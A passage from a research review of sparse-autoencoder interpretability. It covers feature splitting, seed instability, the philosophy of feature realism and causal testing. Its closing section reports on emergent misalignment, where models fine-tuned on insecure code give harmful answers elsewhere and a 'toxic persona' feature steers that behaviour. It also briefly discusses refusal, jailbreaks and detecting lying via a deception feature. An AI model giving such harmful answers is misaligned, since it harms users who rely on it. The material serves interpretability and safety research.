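*A is for Absorption* also measures feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. The test compares how well a probe can detect a starting letter from the single best feature and from the best two. Adding the second feature clearly improved detection for L, which suggests that "starts with L" had split, but made almost no difference for N.

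### What changes in a larger dictionary

Absorption requires a hierarchy of features, but a large enough dictionary can also merge features that vary independently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe any figure with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per figure. The larger dictionary's descriptions are sparser and just as accurate, but it has no separate feature for "blue".

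Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. To test completeness, they used stitching, which adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched SAE probably represents the same information twice. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

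"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE features are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken into smaller features. It did this by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of an existing SAE. The meta-SAE described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these decompositions leave out much of the information in them.

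Absorption would produce the Einstein result. Suppose the network has separate underlying features for "scientist", "German" and Einstein. An SAE that merges them incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, and the merged direction will decompose into the "scientist" and "German" directions plus a remainder. So the experiment is good evidence that the SAE's Einstein feature is not atomic, but the network could still have an atomic variable for Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

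Geometry also limits what splitting can repair. A feature with a ReLU fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the activations that switch on every feature in a group form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show when such a group can pick out a concept exactly. If the activations for some other animals lie between those for dogs, no group can fire together on all dogs and only on dogs, however large the dictionary is.

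### The same training with another random seed

SAEs learn different features even when only their random initial weights differ. This is more surprising than it is for dictionaries of different sizes, which have to differ somehow. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

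By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima in the loss, since training from different starting points ends up in different minima.

Some unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, above the average of 0.72. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better labels.

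The percentage of shared features fell as dictionaries grew, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale. But the number of shared features can rise even as the percentage falls. In an SAE with 131,072 features, a 30% overlap is about 39,000 features, more than the smaller SAEs had in total.

Ghosh and colleagues provide evidence that ordinary scores often don't show which of the disagreeing dictionaries is better. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million, and scores on several other tests were similar too. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's standard at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

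Some of the scores came from tests that Chanin's audit found to be unreliable, so agreement on them means little. Without a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from another seed, it is also hard to know how close to 100% the matches could have come. Still, the reconstruction and feature-matching results together show that dictionaries can reconstruct activations with nearly equal accuracy while containing very different features.

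### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

To find out which features reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder vectors did not have to match.

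The stable features contributed more than the unstable ones to both reconstruction and prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to both.

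Labels for unstable features also contained the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (39% versus 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

Unstable features might be noise, or they might be different ways of describing something that every SAE found. Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second possibility with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They built each activation by adding eight directions from a list of 100, of which 80 had no special arrangement and 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A point in a plane can be written as the sum of many different pairs of directions in that plane, just as the pendulum's ellipse could be written as a sum of circles or a sum of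 swings. Each SAE therefore learned a different set of directions, though all of them found roughly the same plane.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The subspace that best fits the unstable features of one SAE also fits those of the others well. But that subspace is large. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the activation's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Agreement on such a large subspace is much less informative than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

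Unlike label scores, stability also distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but labels for the remaining features could still score well. So stability is better evidence than a high label score that a feature reflects learned structure.

### The underdetermination argument

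Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it supports a rival equally well. Applied to SAEs, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dictionaries are equally good by every available measure but contain different features.
2. No other evidence favours one of them.
3. Therefore no single dictionary is *the* explanation of what the network does.

The experiments with seeds and data support the first premise, at least approximately. But different dictionaries need not contradict each other. If a network has millions of underlying features and an SAE has room for 32,768, two SAEs could each find a different selection of the rarer ones. The other SAE might have left out Paulo and Belrose's feature for Supreme Court citations for this reason. Two dictionaries do conflict when they describe the *same* part of an activation with different variables, as a and m do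 in the dog example, or as different pairs of directions do in a plane.

The second premise is weaker. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet will reveal the difference. Similarly, reconstruction error cannot distinguish the dictionary with a and g from the one with a and m, but the network's later layers might. For instance, some component might respond to the amount of a in the activation whether the animal is a cat or a dog. An account that used m would then have to mention the component's response twice. The SAE's loss does not depend on later layers, so dictionaries with equal loss may not fit all the evidence equally well.

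Even if both premises were true, they would only rule out treating one dictionary as the sole explanation. Whatever all the good dictionaries agree on could still explain something. What non-uniqueness implies about whether features are real is a separate question.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to explain behaviour using only stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. During training, some features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction. Barez and colleagues recommend, more modestly, that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error and present their features as one valid approximate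 decomposition.

Agreement between seeds shows that the method gives consistent results, but every seed can make the same mistake. The merged dog feature has a penalty of 1.41 instead of 2 whatever the starting weights are, so SAEs should agree on it. SAEs trained with a ReLU and the same penalty, on total strength, are the most stable. In one of Gerasimov and colleagues' comparisons, only 0.3% of their features were unstable, against 9.8% for TopK, though they also explained less of the variance (83% against 89%).

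Another reply is to explain behaviour with subspaces instead of individual directions, which works very well in some cases. Leask and colleagues mention work by Engels and others in which a cluster of GPT-2's SAE features traced out a circle of weekdays. The circle is a better unit than any single direction in it. But nobody has a label for a region that takes up more than half of the activation space, and mentioning it would do little to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

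Peng and colleagues defend individual features by adding assumptions and testing what follows from them. If a network has a true list of features, which they call atoms, a small SAE should recover the most common ones, and larger SAEs should recover more of the list while keeping those already found. Their theorem guarantees this for any atom that is common enough compared with the total frequency of the atoms the SAE has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the nth most common atom is proportional to 1/n², an SAE must be four times as large to guarantee twice as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs did much better than the theorem guarantees.

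They tested the theory on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15% and usually almost none.

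The theory also predicts that parent features lost through splitting should return in a large enough SAE, and some did. An SAE with 512 features had a general feature for texts beginning with "a", which fired on at least 88% of the texts starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In an SAE with 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24% to 39% of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts, because each of these groups had its own feature. The general feature recovered in the largest SAEs. The drop also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could have as many active features as the largest, so Peng and colleagues suspect that too tight a limit on active features is the main cause of splitting.

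This is the strongest evidence for a common set of features, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding in *A is for Absorption* that wider SAEs absorb more. The two studies may not actually conflict, because they used different kinds of model and set the number of active features differently. Peng and colleagues' results come from embedding models and may not hold for the internal layers of a text-generating model.

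Their theorem for hierarchies also avoids the dog example by assumption. It supposes that a child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent, in which case the merged dictionary would need a negative amount of "animal". Even then, the data fix only when each feature fires. If zₐ and z_g are the strengths of "animal" and "dog", then for any positive λ

zₐ·a + z_g·g = (zₐ + λ·z_g)·a + z_g·(g − λ·a)

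The right-hand side describes the same activation with a different direction for "dog", and each feature still fires on the same inputs as before. A label based on those inputs would stay the same, but steering the model with the dog feature could give different results depending on λ.

Researchers can add other assumptions, such as preferring the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, or collect a different kind of data. Joshi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. These SAEs provably recover each concept that varies separately, except for its numbering and scale, but they cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Researchers can also alter the network so that the conditions for recovery hold. Barez and colleagues report work in which researchers trained a language model further, together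 with its SAE, while keeping the feature directions perpendicular to one another. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features, but this result applies to the altered model.

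## Whether features are real or only convenient descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines the centre of population of the United States as the point with as many inhabitants north of it as south, and as many east as west. The definition is precise, but the point doesn't affect where people live, and Dennett doubts that it is useful to any scientific theory. Similarly, even if the data and some reasonable assumptions singled out one SAE dictionary, the network might not use its features. Joshi and colleagues accordingly treat identifiability as a question of what researchers can recover, which leaves open what exists.

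### Realism, instrumentalism and pluralism

People use the word "feature" both for the internal state that carries information and for what that information is about. Williams and colleagues call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The Golden Gate Bridge exists, and so does the corresponding direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activation space, because every direction in a space exists. The dispute is about whether the network has a variable of its own along that direction, which its later layers use as a unit.

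Realists hold that SAEs discover variables the network actually uses. Their best argument starts with how the network learned. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that training text describes the same thing, such as a particular bridge, in many ways and many languages. A model predicts text better if it maps all these descriptions to one internal state, so training favours such states. This is a reason to expect unifying variables before anyone trains an SAE. But it doesn't guarantee that an SAE's directions match them, and Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers still debate this.

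Instrumentalists treat features as tools for predicting and controlling a network, and judge them by how useful they are. This view easily allows for SAEs that find different features in the same network, since both sets can be useful. Joshi and colleagues describe a related movement, "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain behaviour. Instrumentalists have more trouble explaining why many SAE features change the network's outputs in the way their labels suggest, even though SAEs are trained without those outputs. They have to accept this agreement as a useful fact, whereas realists can explain it.

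Pluralists think that several decompositions can be legitimate for different purposes. Their best argument is Williams and colleagues' comparison with biology, where no level of description is the only correct one. Unlike an instrumentalist, a pluralist can say that each of these decompositions gets something right about the causes at work. But pluralists need a way to rule out bad decompositions, or they would have to accept every one.

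### Manipulating one thing to affect another

Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) defends realism about entities by looking at what experimenters do with them. According to the London Review of Books' review, a friend told Hacking about a search for free quarks in which the experimenter changed the charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. This led to Hacking's best-known slogan, "if you can spray them then they are real".

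Hacking's full argument requires more than the slogan does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Experiment in Physics*, he worried that changing the charge on a ball was not enough to justify believing in electrons, because it involves only one property of the electron. He was more convinced by devices that physicists build to use several well-understood properties of electrons to "interfere in other more hypothetical parts of nature". His main example is a source of polarised electrons, which physicists used to show that a weak interaction violates mirror symmetry.

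Hacking was writing about physics, and this report extends his argument to SAE features. Steering is the equivalent of spraying electrons, but it is too easy to show that a feature is real. A researcher can add any vector to an activation, and a large enough one will probably change the output whether or not the network represents a variable in that direction. Hacking's stronger standard would require using a feature with known effects to find out what a less familiar part of the network does.

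Critics of Hacking reply that physicists also manipulate quasi-particles. A "hole" in a semiconductor is a place where an electron is missing. It behaves like a positively charged particle, and engineers control the flow of holes in transistors, but the semiconductor contains no such particle. Similarly, steering with an SAE feature could work reliably even if the network's own variables lie along other directions. One might still say that holes are real *as patterns* in what the electrons do, which is closer to Dennett's view.

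### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett, who was writing about beliefs, compared them to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that are useful in physics. He wanted a way to tell useful abstractions from useless ones. In his test, a program prints pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares. The program then adds random noise, more to some pictures than to others.

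Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise has flipped only nine dots, one can instead send a short rule plus a list of exceptions, which takes about 90 bits at ten bits per exception. If it has flipped a quarter of the dots, even the best code needs about 730 bits, and if it has flipped half, no code saves any bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.

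Dennett's test can also be applied to an SAE, though he did not write about them. Suppose an activation consists of 2,304 numbers of 8 bits each, or 18,432 bits. An SAE with 16,384 features describes it with 100 active ones. It takes 14 bits to name a feature and, say, another 8 to give its strength, which makes 2,200 bits. If this reconstruction accounts for 85% of the variance, an exact description must add the error, like Dennett's list of exceptions. The error also has 2,304 numbers, but they are smaller. If the activation and the error both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, each number in the error takes fewer bits by

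½·log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 1.4

The error then takes about 15,300 bits per activation and the whole description about 17,500, a saving of 5%. The dictionary itself takes about 300 million bits, which the savings offset after about 320,000 activations.

The features narrowly pass Dennett's test for real patterns on these figures. Dennett allows us to leave out the exceptions when we care only about the broad pattern, which makes the description far shorter. But an SAE's error may contain something the network uses, so leaving it out is not always safe.

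The test also doesn't show where a pattern comes from. SAEs could compress the activations of Heap and colleagues' random networks, but the structure in those activations may have come from the input text. Because any shorter description counts, two rival dictionaries can both describe real patterns. This fits pluralism better than the kind of realism that requires one correct list of features.

Dennett's test does exclude some descriptions. In a footnote, he considers giving each picture a proper name, such as "F". One such name is short, but a system that can name every possible picture needs 900 bits per name, as many as the picture itself. A dictionary in which each feature fired on a single activation would be a list of proper names, and very large dictionaries come somewhat closer to this.

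*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that data scientists' practice undermines Dennett's traditional justification for real patterns. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse objects that scientists often have to interpret data before they see a pattern, and that the interpretation can create one, as when an fMRI analysis appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon. Labelling SAE features is one such interpretive step. The numbered features and their strengths compress the activations without any labels, so a short description of the activations is no evidence that "deception" is the right name for any feature.

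### Natural kinds

A natural kind is a group whose members have enough in common for findings about some of them to hold for the rest. Samples of gold form a natural kind, because measuring the melting point of one pure sample gives the melting point of the others. Objects that weigh less than a kilogram do not, because they have too little else in common. Realists argue that if a grouping keeps supporting new generalisations, it probably matches a division that exists whether or not anyone recognises it.

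*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) similarly defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. But an SAE feature's threshold comes from training the SAE, whereas a cell's membrane exists before biologists look at it.

We can extend the original argument's test of generalisation to SAE features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well, since it carries over from text to pictures of the bridge. A feature for animals that has stopped firing on dogs does badly, because someone who had studied it on cats and horses would wrongly predict that it fires on dogs. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the similar example of a feature for women's names other than "Lily". He concludes that sparsity is an imperfect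 proxy for meaning and does not lead SAEs to divide meaning along its natural boundaries. Some features in a dictionary may therefore correspond to natural kinds while others do not, so researchers have to test each one.

### Days of the week

Some concepts seem to be curves or surfaces in a model's activations rather than single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. They plotted the model's activations along the axes of greatest variation. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface on which hue ran in a circle. They call such curves and surfaces manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also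 changed gradually, so the shape affects the output.

It is easy to see why an SAE would cut up a circle. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. Three directions at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct every point on it, with one or two active at a time. If a day lies at an angle φ from one direction towards the next, the total strength is

2·cos(60° − φ)

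If one of the days lies exactly on a direction, the average total strength over the week is about 1.64. With one direction per day, the total is only 1 for each day. Training therefore favors seven separate day features if the SAE's dictionary is large enough, and then no entry in the dictionary corresponds to the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of division shattering. The opposite is capture, in which a small, fixed group of features reconstructs the whole manifold. Dilution is an intermediate case, in which many overlapping features reconstruct the manifold together and no small group is enough. They trained five types of SAE on Llama and found mostly dilution. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that fired on years in the same decade. On the manifold for days, the shapes of the borders between features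 differed between types of SAE.

This last result is a problem for the view that the "Wednesday" feature is a variable of the network, since the feature's boundaries depend partly on the tool. It is less of a problem for the view that the circle is real. The circle might also explain things that separate features do not. Suppose the network finds the day three days later by rotating the activation by three-sevenths of a circle. This one rule covers every starting day, whereas with seven unrelated features we would have to list the answer for each day separately.

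Bhalla and colleagues still defend SAEs, arguing that a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has preserved their geometry, even if its individual features do not reveal it. They also tried to group related features with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics that they used to estimate which pairs of features tend to fire together or exclude each other. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping features by comparing their directions worked much less well. They call the Ising method a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

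They also admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope", and do not claim that networks really are sums of such shapes. They chose a concept and selected sentences that varied it before looking at the activations, which may have made the shapes look neater. The gradual change in the model's predictions is harder to explain this way.

### Features that are active on many inputs

SAEs also learn dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and seem to contradict the premise of sparsity. Some fire on about half of tokens. Dense features are hard to label, and researchers suspected that they were by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training itself produced dense features,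 the new SAE should have learned its own, but it learned very few. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones.

Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a variable that can be positive or negative, one for each sign.

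Sun and colleagues identified what some of these features do. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model's next-token prediction is. Ablating this pair made the predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when they fixed the factor by which the network rescales its activations. The pair therefore seems to act largely through the rescaling. This comes close to meeting Hacking's stronger standard, because Sun and colleagues used features to trace a process elsewhere in the network, although earlier work had already suggested where to look.

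Other pairs of features follow different subjects in different texts. In one text, the two features of a pair seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and had a language model judge which of the two subjects each continuation was closer to. For the 11 pairs that worked best, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the judge saw examples from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. So a label such as "healthcare" would not generalise, though "whatever this passage is currently about" might. Sun and colleagues suggest that the network uses these directions to keep track of the active topic.

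The removal experiment is good evidence that the activations contain a dense signal, but weaker evidence that each dense feature is one of the network's variables. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when several variables are almost always active together, an SAE can learn mixtures of them that reconstruct the activations equally well. They also suspect that some dense features are noisy blends of sparse ones. They explained less than half of the dense features they found.

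### Holism and the number of features

If features were basic units of meaning, a network might build the meaning of "king" from features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and argues against it. He defends holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In a language model, these relations are how close the words' vectors are to one another.

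One argument for the composition view is that an SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, so the features must be parts of the activations. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. They could be recombined to make many different words, but this would reveal nothing about what the words mean. The analogy shows that reconstruction alone is not enough to establish the composition view. But it doesn't explain why people can interpret so many features, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of the view.

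His other evidence comes from actual features. For the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, four features from Bricken and colleagues' SAE contribute noticeably. They respond, respectively, to forms of "grow", the ending "-ing", words that predict "me" or "I", and verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature carries most of the meaning, so the SAE has hardly broken that meaning down. A random sample from *Gemma Scope* contains features for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are unlikely building blocks for other meanings.

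This is an argument against treating features as parts of meanings, but it doesn't imply that features are unreal. Grindrod treats them as meaningful units in the same network of similarities as words. But a network needs separate points, and features are directions in a continuous space, where there is always another direction between any two. That would seem to make the number of features infinite. Grindrod replies that the directions in between usually have no meaning. We would not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems", so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete.

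The reply is less convincing for concepts like temperature. Temperatures between cold and hot are meaningful, and Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's descriptions of temperature changed smoothly between them. Grindrod allows for such exceptions, including the word "tall". An SAE can divide a continuous curve into as many pieces as its size allows, so the number of features may be definite for some concepts but not for others. Opposite pairs complicate the count further, since two SAE features may describe a single variable.

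### Which claims depend on realism

Many useful claims do not require features to be real variables. "When this feature fires, the text is usually about coffee" can be true of an arbitrary direction. So can "adding this vector makes the model mention coffee", because the effect of adding the vector does not depend on how anyone decomposes the activation. Claims about a subspace also do not require individual features to be real. For example, a network may track its position in a sentence within a ten-dimensional subspace even if no single feature there matches that position.

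The explanation "The model apologised because it represented the user as angry" requires realism about features, because it is true only if the network contains that representation and the representation helped cause the apology. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the entities in an explanation to be real. They acknowledge that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real, and offer their no-miracles argument instead.

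Claims that something is absent require even more assumptions. Someone who concludes from an inactive deception feature that a model was not lying assumes that the network has a variable for its own deception, that the dictionary contains a matching feature, and that this feature activates every time the model lies. Feature absorption or dilution could make the inference fail even if the network has the variable.

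A pluralist can use different decompositions for different claims. A filter that detects mentions of Wednesday can use a Wednesday feature, while an account of how the network adds days may need the circle that represents all seven days. Both decompositions can be right, because they describe the same part of the activation at different levels of detail. But if two accounts predict different outputs for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, whatever its purpose.

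## Whether features cause the network's behaviour

"The model apologised because it represented the user as angry" is a causal claim. Even if the network has a variable for an angry user and an SAE feature matches it, something else may have produced the apology. Researchers test such claims by ablation and steering, but a change in the output is compatible with several conclusions, most of them weaker than the causal claim.

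### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions ask which things occur together when nobody interferes. Intervention questions ask what happens when someone changes a variable. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in one particular case if a variable had been different. Evidence from one level does not settle questions at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the model's state at some layer.

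To test for association, researchers record whether the model refuses each of many prompts and check whether a layer's activations, h, predict refusal, meaning that P(refuse | h) differs from P(refuse). Even if they do, the layer may not compute refusal. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent wording and affect both h and the refusal, while h itself has no effect. Joshi and colleagues cite Elazar and colleagues, who found that how easily a property could be read from a model's activations was uncorrelated with how much the model relied on that property.

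To intervene, researchers replace h with a chosen value h′, let the rest of the network run, and compare P(refuse | do(h = h′)) with P(refuse), where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. A difference shows that changing h changes refusal on the kinds of prompt tested. But h may not be the only mechanism for refusal, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals).

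A counterfactual question concerns one case, such as whether a model that has just complied with a harmful request would have refused if h had been h′. We can't answer this from an average over many prompts. For example, if an intervention turns 20 refusals into compliance and 20 cases of compliance into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same even though 40 answers have changed.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a counterfactual claim needs a structural model, which specifies how the variables depend on one another and which of them stay fixed. This requirement is easy to meet for whole activations because the network's own arithmetic is a complete structural model, so we can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a different activation. The requirement is harder to meet for features. "If the model had not represented the user as angry" does not specify whether the anger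 feature should be zero, take its average value, or take the value it has on a similar prompt from a calm user. It also leaves open what should happen to features that overlap with the anger feature.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That share depends on how literally the annotators read verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" when assigning them to the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy.

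### Estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question if it could be computed perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define one for the choice between "is" and "are". Their metric m is log P("are") − log P("is"). The model reads "The teacher", but one feature receives the strength a′ that it has when the model reads "The teachers". The feature's indirect effect is

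IE = m("The teacher", with the feature at a′) − m("The teacher")

Suppose the model normally gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "are" 0.04, so m = ln 0.1, or about −2.3. With the substituted strength, it gives them 0.2 and 0.1, so m = ln 0.5, or about −0.7. The indirect effect is then 1.6. The model still gives "is" the higher probability, so a researcher who looked only at the most probable word would record no effect.

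A feature's effect depends on the metric, the prompts, the value substituted for the feature's activation, and what is held fixed. Two studies that make different choices are estimating different quantities, so their results can disagree without either study being mistaken.

### Turning one feature up

Templeton and colleagues tested two claims about their Golden Gate Bridge feature. The first was that the feature is specific, meaning that when it is active, the text is reliably about the bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and it rated the strongest ones highly consistent with the label. The second was that the feature influences behaviour. To test this, they fixed the feature at a high value, and Anthropic reported that Claude's replies then began to focus on the bridge.

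Templeton and colleagues treated other features in the same way. For example, they fixed a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest recorded strength, as Ronge and colleagues describe. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally advised walking. With the feature fixed, it advised walking across the bridge.

Intervention experiments show that pushing the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activation far enough in one direction is sufficient to bring bridges into an answer. They measure the effect of an extreme setting. Explaining why the model mentions the bridge in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco requires measuring a different effect, because the feature is much weaker there and other features may be promoting the same words.

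### Removing features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues removed features instead. They started with a classifier, built on a language model, that was meant to identify a person's profession from a text. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted whether someone was a professor or a nurse, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either gender or profession. A person reviewed the SAE features that most affected the classifier's answers, judged which ones had nothing to do with profession, and ablated them. This method, called SHIFT, requires no examples of male nurses or female professors.

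They then tested the classifier on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts profession. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's profession, how often they matched the person's gender (chance is 50%), and its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons ablated instead of features | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
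| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

This result is better evidence of how the network normally works than the bridge experiment. The features were active at their ordinary strengths, and the original classifier depended on them. A person also predicted the direction of the effect from what the features seemed to mean. General damage can't explain the result, because it would have made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and the classifier got much better.

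The experiment still measures only the average effect of a group of features over many texts. It doesn't show that any one of the ablated features was necessary, or why the classifier called a particular male nurse a professor.

### A feature for a toxic persona

The strongest candidate for a single feature that explains a behaviour comes from research on emergent misalignment. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI, found this effect after training on bad examples from several domains, and in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. It traced the behaviour to features for misaligned personas, especially one for a "toxic persona".

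The study has evidence at two of Pearl's levels, association and intervention. The association is that the toxic-persona feature distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers reveal anything wrong. The interventions are steering with the feature, which makes a model more misaligned, and steering against it, which makes a misaligned model behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rates.

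The second of these results matters more for the explanation. A misaligned model gives harmful answers without any steering, so suppressing the feature tests whether this existing behaviour depends on it. If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that promotes harmful answers on many subjects, that one change is enough to explain why training on code affects medical advice.

Two other explanations are possible. Subtracting a large vector might make any model milder, whatever the vector represents. Or the direction researchers found might reflect a difference between the misaligned model and the original that doesn't cause the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tries to rule out both. It extracts a persona subspace from a model before anyone has made a misaligned version, and it uses a random subspace of the same size as a control for each half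 of its causal argument.

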